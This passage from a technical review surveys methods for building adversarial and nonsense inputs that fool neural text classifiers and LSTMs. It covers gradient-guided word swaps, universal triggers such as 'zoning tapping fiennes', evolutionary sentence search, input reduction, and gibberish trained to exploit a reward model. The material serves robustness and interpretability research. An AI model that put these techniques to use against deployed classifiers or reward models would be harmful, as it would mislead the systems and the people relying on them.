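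A search that stays on real words can be misled too. The gradient of the score is (x_2, x_1), which at A is (0, 1). Switching from A to B changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the gradient predicts a gain of

(−1)·0 + 1·1 = 1.

The real gain is 0. Moving a fraction t of the way from A to B gives a score of t(1 − t), which peaks halfway and returns to 0 at B. The gradient gives the correct slope at A, but changing the word means moving all the way to B.

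An LSTM multiplies in the same way at every step, because it adds the product of the input gate and the new content to its memory cell. Suppose word A gives the gate an input of 5 and the content an input of 0 for one entry of the cell, while word B gives them −5 and 2. Neither word changes that entry much through this product, because A's content is zero and B's gate is almost closed.

| Input | Gate, σ | Content, tanh | Written to the cell |
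|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.964 | 0.006 |
| Half A, half B | 0.500 | 0.762 | 0.381 |

The blend writes about 60 times as much as the better of the two words. So a relaxed search on an LSTM can exploit combinations of gate and content that no word in the dictionary provides.

Errors from projection can also build up along the sequence. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018) describes a dialogue experiment in which no relaxed solution survived projection. The changes at individual words were small, but their effect on the hidden state quickly accumulated. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with an LSTM that summarises news. An attack that searched freely in the embedding space and projected only at the end failed to force a chosen keyword into the summary for any of the 100 sentences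 tested.

Cheng and colleagues then kept the search close to real words by projecting after every step and penalising distance from the nearest word. The full method placed one chosen keyword in the summaries of 99.8% of the sentences in one news dataset, and three chosen keywords in 43.0%. It also penalised changes to the original sentence, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of repeated projection.

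Repeated projection can also fail, because a small step may not get close enough to a new word. In the three-word example, a step of length η along the gradient from A leads to (1, η), and A remains the nearest word until η exceeds 1. With smaller steps, the search projects back to A every time.

### Gumbel-softmax: blends that turn into words

Another remedy keeps the blends but gradually makes them behave like single words. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested it by searching for five-word inputs that strongly activate chosen neurons in Imaginet, a model with two gated recurrent units trained on image captions. One unit predicts the next word of the caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene.

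Their search holds one adjustable number per dictionary word at each position, and the softmax function turns these numbers into blend weights p_v. On its own, this step still allows an even mixture of many words, which the network never met in training. The Gumbel-softmax method therefore adds random noise to the weights and sharpens the result:

q_v = exp((log p_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log p_w + g_w)/τ), with g_v = −log(−log u_v).

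The sum runs over all words w in the dictionary, and each u_v is a random number between 0 and 1. With this form of noise, picking the word with the largest weight q_v selects word v with probability exactly p_v. Lowering the temperature τ makes the largest weight dominate more. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1.

The search runs as follows:

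1. Draw fresh noise and compute the blend q at every position.
2. Feed the blended embeddings to the network and compute the activation of the target neuron.
3. Backpropagate to the adjustable numbers and change them to raise the activation.
4. Repeat while slowly lowering τ, then take the word with the largest weight at each position.

The temperature starts high so that the gradient carries information about many words at once. As the temperature falls, each draw comes closer to a single word, and mixtures lose their advantage. In the three-word example, the even blend of A and B scores 0.25, but a draw with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 scores only about 0.02.

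Poerner and colleagues compared Gumbel-softmax with three simpler relaxed searches and with a search for the best five-word sequence in existing text. The simpler methods adjusted embeddings directly, adjusted word weights without restriction, or used an ordinary softmax. After conversion to words, none of their results produced activations as high as existing text did. The embeddings found by direct search had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. Gumbel-softmax found word sequences with higher activations than existing text in both networks, for output neurons and for groups of hidden neurons.

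| Target neuron | Best existing text | Activation | Gumbel-softmax result | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual feature 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Visual feature 1006 | goalie outfit throwing a ball | 65.00 | footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat | 75.30 |
| Next word "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |

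These results come closer to fooling inputs than the review attacks do, because the search builds the whole sequence without starting from a real sentence. It can find scrambled real words that produce higher activations in a recurrent network than natural phrases do. But Poerner and colleagues measured activation, not confidence. The "umbrella" neuron gives a logit, and the probability of "umbrella" could stay low if other words' logits also rose. Many of the sequences also keep to a topic. People would probably connect "calzone", "sandwhich" and "pizzas" with food, just as they would call a list of compliments positive.

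Gumbel-softmax isn't always the better choice. Yang and colleagues used it differently, to train a separate network that proposes replacements for words in real text. They tested this network against a bidirectional LSTM that sorted questions and answers into ten topics, and it did worse than a method that replaced the words with the largest gradients and projected to the dictionary. Trying candidate words on the LSTM itself worked best, but that takes a lot of computation because it needs one run of the LSTM for every candidate at every position it changes.

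### Letting the gradient shortlist real words

The cost falls sharply if the gradient first narrows down the candidates. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the ranking step. If a position now holds token a, with embedding e_a, the estimated gain from switching to token b is

gain(a → b) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇S,

where S is the score that the search tries to raise and ∇S is its gradient at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network provide the gradients for every position, and cheap multiplications then rank every possible swap. This is the calculation that predicted a gain of 1 for switching from A to B.

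Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a network that sorts news articles into four classes. The network reads each article character by character, builds a vector for each word with convolutions and passes these vectors to a two-layer LSTM. They used a beam search to choose combinations of changes, keeping the ten most promising partial solutions at each step. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they got the network to assign a wrong class with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

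Single-token changes guided by gradients can therefore produce wrong labels with high confidence. The texts remained legible, however, and people's median accuracy in classifying them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words in a convolutional review classifier and allowed only close synonyms, to preserve meaning, they could make just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly. A search for fooling inputs doesn't have to preserve meaning, so it can use the entire dictionary.

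HotFlip relies on the estimated gains. He and Glass added a check in which the network itself scores the most promising candidates. They designed the method to make a dialogue model produce a chosen reply, but it works for a classifier if the score is the log-probability of the target class:

1. Start with a sequence of random words.
2. At the first position, use the gradient to shortlist the 100 most promising words.
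3. Put each of them in that position, run the network, and keep the best one if it raises the score.
4. Do the same at each remaining position, which completes one sweep.
5. Repeat the sweeps until one brings no improvement, or after 50 sweeps.

He and Glass ran the search from ten random starts and kept the best result. For a sequence of 20 words, one sweep takes 2,000 trial runs of the network plus 20 gradient computations, whereas trying every word in a 10,000-word dictionary at each position would take 200,000 runs. Since every candidate is a real word, the result doesn't need to be projected onto words at the end, and the final score is the network's actual response to the text.

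In the three-word example, the check catches the false prediction. The gradient at A ranks B first, but the network scores B at 0, so the search stays at A. But the check can't recover a good word that the gradient left off the shortlist. A fourth word, D = (−2, −1), would score 2. From A, D has the lowest estimated gain, −1, so a short list would omit it. From C, where the gradient is (0, −1), D has the highest estimated gain, 1, so a search that starts there finds it immediately. This is one reason to use several random starts.

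Changing one word at a time can also miss pairs of words that work only together. One word might write a value into the memory cell that helps only if a later word leaves the forget gate open, so neither change raises the score by itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports a proof by Lei and colleagues that a greedy search for replacements achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result on convolutional and recurrent text classifiers. Such guarantees usually depend on diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement never helps more after other replacements than before them. A pair of words that work only together violates that condition, so the guarantee can't be assumed for every LSTM.

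### Universal triggers

The best-known use of shortlisted swaps on LSTMs is a search for universal triggers, short sequences that push a network towards a chosen answer on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, 2019) placed three words in front of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main target was a bidirectional LSTM with 86.4% accuracy.

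The search starts with "the the the" in front of a batch of, for example, positive sentences. It averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch, ranks the dictionary by estimated gain and shortlists 20 words. It tries each word on the batch and keeps the one that most raises the probability of "negative". Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words on a list of sentiment terms, because it could otherwise have put "awful" in front of every sentence.

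| Trigger | Sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| zoning tapping fiennes | Positive | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| comedy comedy blutarsky | Negative | 86.6% | 23.6% |

A single trigger word reduced accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a bidirectional LSTM whose word embeddings depend on context and spelling. They searched over characters for this model, and the meaningless four-character word "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive sentences from 89.1% to 51.5%.

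They also found that ranking words by estimated gain converged faster than taking a gradient step and projecting to the nearest word, which is roughly what Papernot and colleagues had done. Trying more candidates per position greatly improved the triggers, but a wider beam helped little or not at all in classification. Different random starts reached similar scores, so the networks had many effective triggers.

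Some triggers exploit patterns in the training data. In a task where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" to the second sentence reduced the accuracy of an LSTM-based model on true inferences from 89.49% to 0.03%. Of all the words in the dataset, "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction". The added word can change what the sentence means, so this result isn't clearly a case of fooling. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is better evidence, since it gives a reader no reason to think a film is bad.

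Even so, Wallace and colleagues always added their sentiment triggers to real sentences, and they reported accuracy, not confidence. A trigger that makes the network misclassify a positive sentence might leave it 60% or 99% confident in the wrong label, and the trigger might have a different effect on its own. The search doesn't need real text, though. Wallace and colleagues also optimised a trigger against GPT-2, a transformer language model, without any user text and got similar results. Using that version on an LSTM classifier would be a direct search for fooling inputs.

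Later work on triggers has mostly moved away from nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect sequences such as "zoning tapping fiennes", and looks for more natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported effective triggers that looked natural to people. Natural wording helps an attacker avoid detection, but a trigger that reads like ordinary English can't be a fooling input.

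## Evolving nonsense sentences from random words

A gradient search needs access to the network's weights. Someone who can only submit text and read the returned probabilities has to search by trial, changing the text and keeping each change that raises the score. Because this search doesn't use the classifier's inner workings, the same program can run on an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer. The number of queries measures how much work the search takes, where a query is one run of the network on one input.

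Testing every possible input is feasible only when inputs are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested every one-token answer on ten reward models, which rate answers so that developers can train language models on the ratings. It stopped at one token because the number of combinations grows so quickly with length. A dictionary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word inputs and 10^36 nine-word inputs.

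### Changing one symbol at a time

The simplest search is a hill climb, which changes one symbol at random and keeps the change only if the score rises. Gupta and colleagues used it on pixels, and two of them later tried it on strings of letters in *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026). The strings were programs in Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that can copy themselves. Each program had nine instructions, each written as a letter from a to z. An earlier project had tested all 5.43 trillion such strings and found 36,171 that replicate, so the right answer is known for every string and nobody has to judge whether a result is meaningless.

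They trained a plain network, neither convolutional nor recurrent, to tell replicators from random strings, and it classified 99.97% of test strings correctly. They then ran 1,560 hill climbs, half from random strings and half from a single repeated letter. Although none of the resulting strings could replicate, the network's average confidence that they were replicators reached 100% within 150 queries. That is fewer than the 225 queries it would take to try every one-letter change to a nine-letter string.

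The training data included almost 29,000 random strings labelled as non-replicators, and the network gave the random starting strings about 0% confidence. Low scores on random inputs therefore don't guarantee that a search will fail to find fooling inputs. Most of the final strings were three or four letters away from a true replicator, so they had some of the right features in the wrong combination.

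Results depended heavily on the search method, even with the same network and the same 300 queries:

| Search from random strings | Average best confidence |
|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 100% |
| Population of 30, breeding from the top scorers | 99.3% |
| Population of 30, breeding from winners of small contests | 87.3% |
| Sometimes accept a worse string | 43.1% |
| Accept every change | 19.3% |

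A researcher who tried only the fourth method might have called this network fairly robust. The hill climb worked best here, but it can miss pairs of symbols that work only together. From random starts, it also reached an average of 100% on a convolutional network and a small transformer. Gupta and Adami did not test a recurrent network.

### The Evolutionary Fooling Sentences Generator

Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020), in *EFSG*, adapted the 2014 image experiments to sentences. Their main task used CoLA, a collection of about 10,700 English sentences from the linguistics literature, each marked as acceptable or not. The classifier gives each input a score between 0 and 1 for "grammatical", and the Evolutionary Fooling Sentences Generator (EFSG) searches for word strings that score close to 1. A high score for scrambled words is clearly an error.

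The search runs as follows:

1. Draw nine words at random, each with a probability proportional to its frequency in the training set.
2. Make 5,000 copies of this string and replace one random word in each with a new draw.
3. Score all 5,000 with the classifier.
4. For each new sentence, pick two parents, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
5. Fill each of the nine positions with the word from one parent or the other, at even odds.
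6. Replace one random word in the result.
7. Repeat from step 3, for 125 rounds in all.

This takes about 625,000 queries. Without step 5, called crossover, the average score stopped rising after about 20 rounds. All the sentences descend from one random string, and crossover can combine useful words that arose in different lines of descent.

The selection step puts little pressure on sentences to improve once most of them score well, because a sentence that scores 0.99 is only 2% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 0.97. Every new sentence is also mutated, so the best one rarely survives unchanged, whereas the archive of Nguyen and colleagues keeps its best entry until a better one replaces it. These weaknesses may partly explain why EFSG needed thousands of sentences per round to produce many high scores.

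A sentence counts as fooling if it scores above 0.975. Di Giovanni and Brambilla chose this threshold because 75% of the grammatical training sentences score higher. A fooling sentence only has to score higher than the lowest quarter of those.

| Model attacked | Evolved sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | round dog students loved the phrase over waffles arrived | 0.986 |
| BERT large | oedipus yolk oedipus fatter sunny john john john propane | 0.985 |
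| RoBERTa base | play please all cooking savings ok so can the | 0.9997 |

BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, are both transformers. EFSG can run on any classifier that returns a score, but these results are not evidence about recurrent networks.

No human judges checked the sentences. Di Giovanni and Brambilla assumed that random mutation and crossover would nearly always produce ungrammatical strings, and printed samples in support. But the search favours whatever raises the grammaticality score, which can include real grammar. The first sentence in the table contains a grammatical clause, "students loved the phrase", and two other printed samples contain "students sang the phrase". The printed strings are still ungrammatical as wholes, but they are weak evidence about the thousands that were not printed. Di Giovanni and Brambilla also did not compare their results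 with 625,000 purely random sentences, which would have shown how much evolution improved on random sampling.

To see whether the sentences exploited quirks of a single network, Di Giovanni and Brambilla took those evolved on one BERT base model and tested them on other models. They did the same for MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model shown the sentences | Misclassified, grammaticality | Misclassified, paraphrase |
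|---|---|---|
| Other BERT base models with the same training | 99% | 97% |
| BERT large | 84% | 77% |
| RoBERTa base | 48% | 46% |

Misclassification here requires only a score above one half. On the other BERT base models, about 40% of the fooling sentences for grammaticality also passed the stricter threshold. RoBERTa rejected about half of the sentences, but when EFSG ran on RoBERTa itself, the average grammaticality score rose higher than it did for BERT. Transfer rates can therefore make a network look more robust than it is. If an LSTM rejected sentences evolved on BERT, it would still need to be tested with sentences evolved on the LSTM itself.

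The paraphrase task was harder. EFSG kept one real sentence fixed and evolved the other for 250 rounds, or about 1.25 million queries. For "The largest gains were seen in prices, new orders, inventories and exports", it found "more results borrowed new wants I imported volume was seeing ordered ordered", which BERT base scored at 0.980. The overlap in vocabulary may have helped. For three of six other fixed sentences, EFSG found no string that BERT base accepted as a paraphrase. Length alone doesn't explain these failures, since EFSG failed with a sentence of 14 words but not with one of 20. It also found no fooling sentences for BERT large or RoBERTa on this task. Di Giovanni and Brambilla suggest that more rounds or other settings might have succeeded, so the searches may have missed fooling inputs that exist, as many searches with directly encoded images did in 2014.

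### AddAny: word strings that misled recurrent networks

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give direct evidence that trying words one at a time can fool recurrent networks. They attacked Match-LSTM and BiDAF, two models built on LSTMs with attention that answer questions by selecting a span of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their AddAny method appends ten words to the paragraph, in any order and without regard for grammar.

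AddAny begins with a string of ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most common in English. It visits the positions in random order and tries 20 random common words plus every word of the question at each one. It keeps the word that most reduces the expected F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. It stops as soon as the model's top answer has no overlap with the correct one. After three unsuccessful passes, it adds four new random strings and searches all five for up to three more passes. For a question of ten different words, one pass over one string takes 300 queries, and a search that uses all its passes takes 5,400.

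| F1 score, 1,000 questions | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| With AddAny's ten words | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| With common words only | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |

(An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained copies.) The variant in the last row could not use words from the question. It lowered scores much less, so much of AddAny's success came from words that made the string look relevant. Still, strings of common words alone cut the average score from 75.7 to 46.1.

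Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found no case where the added words contradicted the correct answer. The added words were mostly specific to the network they were made for. The strings that brought a single Match-LSTM down to 7.6 left the Match-LSTM ensemble at 54.1 and the two BiDAF models at 57.1 and 60.9.

AddAny thus shows that trial and selection can find gibberish that strongly influences an LSTM-based model. It didn't test whether gibberish alone can fool one, because a real paragraph and question were always present. The search also stopped at the first wrong answer, so the models may not have been confident in that answer. A version for fooling inputs would drop the paragraph and replace expected F1 with the probability of a chosen class.

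### Setting up the search on an LSTM

EFSG would run unchanged on an LSTM grammaticality classifier, but some of its settings suit recurrent networks poorly. For example, its sentences have a fixed length. Length hardly mattered for grammaticality on BERT, where strings of different lengths were about equally easy to evolve. It may matter more on an LSTM, because the network's state depends on how many steps it has run.

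Allowing insertions and deletions solves this but makes some mutations more disruptive. In an LSTM that reads forwards, a new word at the beginning changes the state in which the network reads every later word, while a new word at the end leaves all earlier states unchanged. The search in *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) adds short strings to real documents to change the answers of Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities. It substitutes, inserts, deletes, swaps or copies words, applies one to three edits at a time, and limits the string to 32 tokens. Once a string works, the search tries to shorten it. A shorter fooling input is easier to study because fewer of its words are there by accident.

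Their selection step also avoids EFSG's weakness. The search always keeps the 16 best strings and chooses parents by rank, so a string scoring 0.99 ranks above one scoring 0.97 however small the gap. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes. At that rate, EFSG's 625,000 queries would take more than ten hours, though an LSTM on the researcher's own computer can score many sentences in parallel.

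Crossover needs a different form when sentence lengths vary, because a given position may exist in only one parent. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) cuts two texts at the same random point and swaps everything after it. This also suits a recurrent network better, because the new sentence has the same hidden states as its first parent up to the cut. EFSG's word-by-word mixing can change the state from the first position onwards and so break up a sequence of words that worked well together. Even with a single cut, the words after it follow a different state than they did in their original sentence, so their effect may change. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) used a genetic search with one-point crossover and up to 100,000 queries per run to find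 nonsense strings that disrupt the memory of Mamba, a modern recurrent language model. That search scored candidates by the model's internal activations, so it needed more access to the model than EFSG does.

The search should use the same units as the network's input. A word-based LSTM typically maps every string outside its dictionary, such as "xqzt" or "blorf", to a single "unknown" token, so evolving letters would achieve little. The search has far fewer options at each step if the network takes characters as input. A nine-word string over a 10,000-word dictionary has about 90,000 possible one-word substitutions, while a 45-character string over an alphabet of 27 has 1,170 one-character substitutions. Drawing words by training frequency, as EFSG does, guarantees that each word appeared in training. Without this restriction, a high score might come from embeddings that training hardly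 adjusted.

The choice between one search per class and a shared archive matters less for text classifiers with two or three classes than it did for ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues found that single-class searches gave the same results as their archive, but less efficiently. In a robot-design experiment, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* found no significant difference in the best single solution, but the archive produced many more solutions that were good and varied. An archive could therefore be more useful for sequences if it had one slot for each combination of class and length. Inserting a word into the best eight-word string would produce a candidate for the nine-word slot, and the finished archive would show how confidence changes with length.

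The starting point also has to be random. Most evolutionary searches on sequences start from real inputs. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, begins with 60 sets of up to five word changes to a real text. A baseline in *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization* (2026) starts from a given protein and mutates one amino acid at a time until a classifier is 95% confident in a new class. The operators in both searches would also work on random strings.

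### What could replace the indirect image encoding

EFSG stores a sentence word by word, much like the direct image encoding. Text has no standard equivalent of the indirect encoding, in which one mutation could change many pixels together, but there are several candidates.

A template fixes some words and evolves the rest. In "the ___ students ___ the ___", the search chooses three words instead of six, which reduces the possibilities from 10^24 to 10^12 with a 10,000-word dictionary. But the fixed words supply real grammar, so the results are less likely to be nonsense, and a template like this would be unsuitable for a grammaticality test.

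Repeating a short phrase keeps the search small without adding grammar. The algorithm could store three words and the number of times to repeat them, so that changing one word changes it throughout the sequence. The evolved images had similar repeated motifs, and extra copies often raised confidence slightly. However, an LSTM is in a different state when it processes each copy, so later copies may have a different effect from the first.

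The most flexible option is a text generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a sentence. The search mutates the code, and a small change can alter several words at once. In *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020) used this method on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. The generator was also an LSTM, trained on separate reviews, and its latent codes had 128 numbers.

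The search starts with 50 random codes and keeps the ten whose sentences come closest to the desired prediction. It makes two mutated copies of each by adding random noise, and then selects again. Each mutation also repeats part of the previous one,

v ← 0.3 μ + 0.7 v,

where v is the new random change and μ is the change that produced the parent. Since the parent survived selection, μ probably pointed in a useful direction. On a separate task with pictures of faces, this momentum term reduced the average number of queries from 323 to 263. Gradient descent with momentum needed 378 and failed in 45 of 1,000 runs.

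The LSTM classified all the printed reviews with more than 95% confidence. Many were ordinary, such as "this is a great film and i recommend it to anyone". Other classifications were wrong or doubtful, with "the film is well paced and it is not that good" labeled positive and "the film is not that bad" labeled negative. Barbalau and colleagues conclude that the LSTM reacted to words such as "good" and ignored the negation. A score-only search can therefore find text that an LSTM misclassifies with high confidence. But these sentences are meaningful, because the generator learned to write reviews and the search can produce only what the generator writes. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) had searched a generator's codes in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* to keep their adversarial examples natural.

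In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) generated nonsense by letting a language model write an answer and then replacing every token with another according to a fixed random table. They scored the gibberish with a reward model and used only these scores to train the language model further. The reward model was a transformer that ranked first on a public benchmark.

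| Text scored | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 |
| Scrambled answers after training | 43.78 |

After training, all 800 scrambled answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random tokens scored low, so the reward model did not simply favour gibberish. A second version scrambled the text by reading one model's token numbers with another model's vocabulary. The first 1,792 tokens of these answers scored only about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 averaged more than 30, so a search restricted to short strings would have missed them.

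The same trick could also be applied to the LSTM experiment of Barbalau and colleagues, with a fixed table scrambling the generator's words before they reach the classifier. But searching the latent codes alone might not be enough. In the work of Zhang and colleagues, scrambled ordinary answers scored even lower than random tokens until training changed the generator.

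## Turning real sentences into nonsense by deleting or replacing words

A search can also start from a real sentence and remove its meaning without changing the network's answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did this with LSTMs by deleting words, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) also used LSTMs but replaced words with prepositions, in *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation*. These experiments are the most direct evidence that recurrent networks can stay confident on text that people can't make sense of.

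### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues began with a common way of explaining a prediction, which is to measure how much confidence the network loses when a word is missing. The importance of word x_i is

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x_(−i)),

where f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted label y for the whole input x, and x_(−i) is the input without word i. Explanations usually highlight the words with the highest importance. Input reduction removes the ones with the lowest:

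1. Record the network's prediction for the full input.
2. Estimate the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

Computing exact importance values takes one run of the network per word. Feng and colleagues approximated them by multiplying each word's embedding by the gradient at that position. This product is HotFlip's estimate of the effect of replacing the word with a vector of zeros, with the sign reversed. In a recurrent network, replacing a word with zeros only approximates deleting it, because deletion also removes a step and moves every later word one step earlier. Feng and colleagues report that the shortcut nevertheless chose the same words as testing every deletion.

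Deleting the least important word each time doesn't always give the shortest result, so the method adds a beam search. The beam width is five while at least eight words remain, three at six words, and one at four words or fewer.

They applied the method to three tasks, each with two inputs, and shortened only one of them.

| Task | Input left intact | Input shortened | Average words left |
|---|---|---|---|
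| SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph | Paragraph | Question | 2.27 |
| SNLI: decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither | First sentence | Second sentence | 1.50 |
| VQA: answer a question about a picture | Picture | Question | 2.30 |

All three models contain LSTMs, according to the paper's supplement and the original model descriptions. None is purely recurrent, but each passes the shortened text through a recurrent network. The SQuAD model, from *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017), runs a bidirectional LSTM over the paragraph and a second recurrent network over the question, then picks the start and end of the answer. The SNLI model, from *Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching for Natural Language Sentences* (Wang, Hamza and Florian, 2017), reads both sentences with one bidirectional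 LSTM, compares them word by word and combines the comparisons with a second bidirectional LSTM. For VQA, Feng and colleagues used the design from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017). An LSTM reads the question, a convolutional network processes the picture, and the final LSTM state helps select which parts of the picture to use.

In the best-known example, a SQuAD paragraph explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system and that Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

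How the model reads the question helps explain why one word can be enough. The model represents a question as a weighted average of its hidden states, with weights that add up to one. A lone "did" therefore gets all the weight, and the resulting vector doesn't shrink as the question gets shorter. Deletion also affects how the model reads the paragraph, because one of the features Chen and colleagues attach to each paragraph word marks whether it appears in the question. Deleting "Tesla" and "money" from the question removed the marks for those words, but the model's confidence still went up.

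Across the three tasks, the text often shrank to a single word. The models' average confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA, but individual cases varied more. When "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", the SNLI model still predicted "contradiction", but its confidence dropped from 0.977 to 0.706.

### Why the important words disappear

Removing the least important word at each step should leave the most important ones at the end, but this fails in one SQuAD example. The paragraph names the practice sites of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model continued to choose Stanford University, the Broncos' site. Its probabilities for the start and end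 of that answer were 0.90 and 0.89 for the full question and 0.93 and 0.90 for "Where did practice Super?" Deleting "Where" then cut them to 0.40 and 0.50. The method still accepted "did practice Super?" as a valid reduction because the answer hadn't changed, so a valid reduction can keep the label without keeping the model's confidence.

Deleting words also changes the importance of those that remain. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Feng and colleagues point out that a ranking of words treats the prediction as a weighted sum, whereas these networks combine words non-linearly. A word's importance holds only for the sentence in which it was measured, so the early rankings no longer apply after several deletions.

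Overtraining doesn't seem to be the cause. Networks often become more overconfident late in training, so Feng and colleagues repeated the reduction on copies of the SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier copies gave similar results.

### How much meaning is left

To test the reduced texts on people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They showed the full text to one group of crowd workers and the reduced text to another. Workers also saw the original next to two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one from random deletions to the same length, and chose which shortened version they preferred.

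| | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, reduced text | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The models still answered every reduced version correctly, because the method never allows the prediction to change. People lost most of their accuracy on SQuAD and on entailment, where they scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Those two results are strong evidence that the models needed far less information than people do.

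The other SNLI rows are less clear. People scored almost as well on reduced neutral examples as on full ones, and still got 60.60% of the contradictions right. They may have guessed these two labels whenever a fragment made little sense, but that can't explain the whole result. Someone who ignored the text would get accuracies that add up to 100% across the three labels, whatever mix of guesses they made. On the reduced sentences the accuracies add up to 141%, compared with 208% on the full ones, so people still found some evidence in the remaining words.

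In the printed examples, the words left after deletion are still enough to support a sensible answer. For a picture caption about a man in a black shirt, the sentence "the man is wearing a blue shirt" was reduced to "blue", the word that makes it a contradiction. For a caption about a tan dog jumping over a toy, "A dog playing" was reduced to "dog", and "entailment" is a sensible answer to that. A question about what kind of pants a girl is wearing became "kind of pants wearing", which most people could answer from the picture.

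Other leftover words may work because of patterns in the training data. After a caption about a man with his mouth open who is adjusting dials, "A man is sleeping" was reduced to "sleeping", with the label "contradiction". The label is a fair inference, but Feng and colleagues also note that the second sentences in SNLI contain enough clues to train a classifier that never sees the first. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the leftover words must contain something that both models learned from the data, whether real evidence or a shortcut.

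Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) use almost the same procedure to find a model's evidence. *What made you do this?* looks for the smallest set of words that keeps a network's output above a chosen threshold, and treats that set as a sufficient reason for the decision. Each removed word is replaced with an average embedding, so the text keeps its length and the remaining words keep their positions. The search masks every word in turn, rather than stopping when confidence first dips, then restores words in reverse order until the output is back above the threshold. If the fully masked text already scores above the threshold, the method returns nothing, because the decision is then a default that no particular word explains. Input reduction has no such check, so a leftover word like "did" may be one the model relies on or one it ignores.

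*Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) also treats the words left after input reduction as explanations. It applies the method to BERT on a task where the model judges the sentiment towards a named feature of a product or service, and reports that most of the reduced inputs it discusses could be interpreted meaningfully. The method never deleted the name of the feature, which helped to keep them readable. Whether a reduced input is nonsense therefore depends on the task and the sentence.

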